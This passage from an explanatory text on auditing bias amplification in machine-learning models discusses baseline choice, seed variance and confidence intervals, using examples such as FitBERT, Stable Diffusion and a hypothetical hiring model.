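| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

With two pronouns, the task-to-attribute score is the average change in the share of the pronoun that fits the stereotype. A score of 0.137 against a baseline of one half means that FitBERT gave this pronoun an average probability of about 64 percent. That is slightly above its share in Wikipedia but well below that sex's share of the actual workforce, which the last row implies was about 76 percent.

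None of these baselines is correct for every purpose. Someone using the model to draft job advertisements would probably want the pronouns to be equally likely, while a labour economist might want them to match the workforce. Wikipedia comes closest to a training baseline, because BERT learned partly from it, but the counts are rough. For instance, "She went to see the doctor" is counted as linking "she" to the occupation "doctor", even though "she" isn't the doctor.

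The average also obscures FitBERT's overall tendency towards "he", which amplified the bias for some occupations and reduced it for others. Wang and Russakovsky therefore warn against concluding from the negative score that the model raises no concern.

### Captions and prompts

The training data can be a misleading baseline even when they are public. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. It learned from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They gave it four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", for 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each combination. An image classifier then estimated the gender of each person. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the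 percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

In their example, women were 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent in the generated ones. The distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. But many training captions mention gender, and the prompts do not. Women were 40 percent of the engineers in training pictures whose captions had a gender word and 10 percent in those whose captions had none. The second figure matches the generated pictures, so the amplification disappears when they are compared only with training pictures whose captions don't mention gender.

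The reason is that people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions contained a gender word for 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones. The captions also describe different people from those the model generates. The "presidents" in LAION include heads of companies and clubs, while the model generated heads of state for "president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using captions closer to the prompts.

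| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | Short | 12.57 |
| The same, without gender words | Short | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | Short | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Short | 4.35 |
| Random captions | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Random captions without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

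The figure of 0.68 is weak evidence that the model adds little bias, because a prompt that includes "female mechanic" specifies which gender to draw. The 2.05 is a fairer estimate of what the model adds when the descriptions match. Both are significantly above zero. Most of the 4.35 points in the fourth row came from two of the four prompts. The amplification was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]" and 1.11 for the prompt about a face. Because the results vary so much between prompts, we can learn little about the model from a test that uses only one.

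The original 12.57 points still matter to users, because people type short prompts and get pictures that are more lopsided than the collection the model learned from. The study changes the likely remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts, whereas an auditor who blamed the learning procedure might have changed the network. The averages leave out every occupation where the majority switched from one gender to the other.

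### Training labels or test labels

Classifiers raise a similar problem when the people in the test data differ from those in the training data. The result then depends on whether the auditor compares the predictions with the training labels, as in the 2017 measure, or with the test labels, as in directional bias amplification.

Suppose a model trained on the hiring record assesses 200 new applicants and hires 60 men and 40 women. Recruiters who assess the same people independently choose 55 men and 45 women, and their choices serve as the test labels. The model has the same disparity as its training labels, so its added bias relative to them is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Its disparity is larger than the recruiters', so its added bias relative to the test labels is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10.

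The test baseline is better for measuring what the model does, because both gaps come from the same people. With the training baseline, a change in who applies looks like a change the model made. But test labels cost money, and some, such as whether a person reoffends, take years to arrive. With either baseline, the predictions have to be for people outside the training data, because a model that has memorised its training labels will show no added bias on them, even if it adds bias when predicting for other people.

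If a developer does not disclose the training data, an auditor can't measure how much training added to the bias in those data. For a classifier, the best baseline is then the test labels, since the comparison requires only new cases, their labels and the model's outputs. For a model that generates text or images, the auditor can use a public dataset that the model was probably trained on, or real-world statistics. Seshadri and colleagues note that a comparison with real-world statistics instead measures how well the data and the model together reflect reality. Even their study lacked part of the baseline, because Stable Diffusion processes prompts using CLIP, a separate model whose training data are not public. They could not tell how much of the bias came from CLIP.

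In these cases, it is sensible to compute the score against several baselines and name the baseline with each result. If the sign is the same for all of them, the conclusion is fairly safe. FitBERT's task-to-attribute score changes sign with the baseline, so "BERT amplifies gender bias" is a finding only if the baseline is stated.

### Equally accurate models

Training a neural network uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A single number, the random seed, determines all of these random numbers. Models trained from different seeds are often equally accurate but have different disparities, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

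Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network on CelebA portraits to predict "big nose" and "young", with five runs of each. The networks ranked consistently by average precision, a measure of accuracy. But their 95 percent intervals overlapped for both attribute-to-task amplification and the difference in false-positive rates, so the experiment could not show which network was fairer. Changing the ratio of pictures that fit the stereotype (such as young women) to pictures that break it had a larger effect, and changed the amplification by more than chance would explain.

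Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a cautious test for a difference. If two averages are 0 and 3, each with a standard error of 1, their 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero. Researchers who compare two models should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself. Wang and Russakovsky checked 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 gave at least one fairness result without error bars.

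Language models have the same problem. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with three seeds and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Some scores were stable, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Accuracy on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less. Averages over the seeds were more dependable. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that a score that changes a lot between seeds reflects the seed more than the model or its data. It also suggests a check that takes less compute: comparing the model shortly before the end of training with the finished version, since their scores should be almost equal.

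### How wide the interval is

Even for one finished model, the added bias is uncertain because the test data are only a sample of people. The labels and predictions in that sample belong to the same individuals, so the calculation should use each person's prediction minus their label. This is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for agreement. With the error shares FP and FN defined earlier and n people in a group, the squared standard error of the group's average is

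(FP + FN − (FP − FN)²) / n.

Model B wrongly accepts 10 of 100 men and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 women. Each group contributes (0.10 − 0.01)/100 = 0.0009 to the variance of the added bias, so the standard error is √0.0018 = 0.042 and the 95 percent interval is 0.20 ± 0.08, or 0.12 to 0.28. Model B clearly adds bias, but the true amount could be little more than half the measured 0.20.

A smaller effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model hires 62 men and 38 women and disagrees with the recruiters about 12 people of each sex. Its added bias is 0.04 ± 0.10. To narrow that margin to 0.02, an auditor would need about 2,300 people in each group.

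Paired resampling, a form of bootstrapping, gives a similar interval without the formula. The auditor draws 100 men at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each man's label and prediction together. The auditor does the same for the women, then computes the added bias. After repeating this a few thousand times, the auditor takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

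Labels and predictions need to be resampled in pairs because a sample that happens to contain many strong applicants raises both, and most of this cancels in the difference. Resampling them separately would give 0.20 ± 0.19 for Model B, more than twice the correct width. Separate resampling can also make the interval too narrow. For the altered Model A, which hires 40 women whom the recruiters rejected and none whom they chose, it would give a standard error of 0.069 for the women's average, when the correct value is 0.089.

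This method works better for rates than for HFM. A resample leaves out about 37 percent of the people on average, including some who are the nearest counterparts of people still in it. The averaged distance therefore tends to be too large for both the labels and the predictions.

Resampling people accounts for only one source of chance, and the right interval depends on the question. A school that has bought one scoring model should keep that model fixed and resample pupils. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method adds bias has to retrain the model from several seeds. For the ten runs on the fourth item of the science test (mean 1.56 points, standard deviation 1.26), the interval for the mean is roughly 0.7 to 2.5, so the method adds bias on average. The bias added by a single model trained this way could still plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 4 points. Neither interval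 allows for a wrong baseline, since resampling unfair labels reproduces their unfairness.

### Data or training

Some researchers reject dividing bias between the data and the learning procedure. Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* argues that real data will always be messy and that nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause bias, so developers have to consider how their own choices affect groups with few records. Hooker's examples are how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data.

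Experiments support the view that the two causes interact. Hall and colleagues found that networks generally added more bias when their training data were more biased, until the data were almost as biased as possible. The amount that training "adds" therefore depends partly on the data.

Added bias cannot always be divided into shares for each of its causes. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a hiring model on records that include few women, and the added bias is 0.10. It would have been 0.02 with longer training, and zero with equal numbers of men and women in the records. Longer training alone would therefore remove 80 percent of the added bias and balanced data alone would remove all of it, so the two shares would sum to 180 percent.

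The main reply to the objection is that the company can still use these figures to choose a repair. Yeom and Tschantz treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, since the cause may be the learning algorithm, a mismatch between the labels and the construct, or a lack of useful features. Plečko and Bareinboim separate inherited disparity from disparity the optimisation introduced, so that a regulator can accept one without accepting the other. A finer breakdown can also rule out a repair. When Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO pictures, the attribute-to-task score fell from 0.35 to 0.21 points for televisions but stayed at about −0.75 for dining tables. Hiding the person might therefore help with televisions but would do nothing for dining tables.

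Other critics think both answers are too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems* discusses Amazon's recruitment algorithm and asks whether the fault lay in the data, the choice of algorithm, the marginalisation of women in technology or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. It argues that people create the problem by choosing where to locate it. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* warns that work on "debiasing" deals with only some kinds of bias and can distract from more serious harms.

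These criticisms apply most strongly to an organisation that treats a low score as permission to use a system. They apply less strongly to using the split to guide repairs, because someone still has to decide whether to correct the records or retrain the model. Both would be worth doing for Model B, but whether the employer should let software choose its staff is a separate decision.
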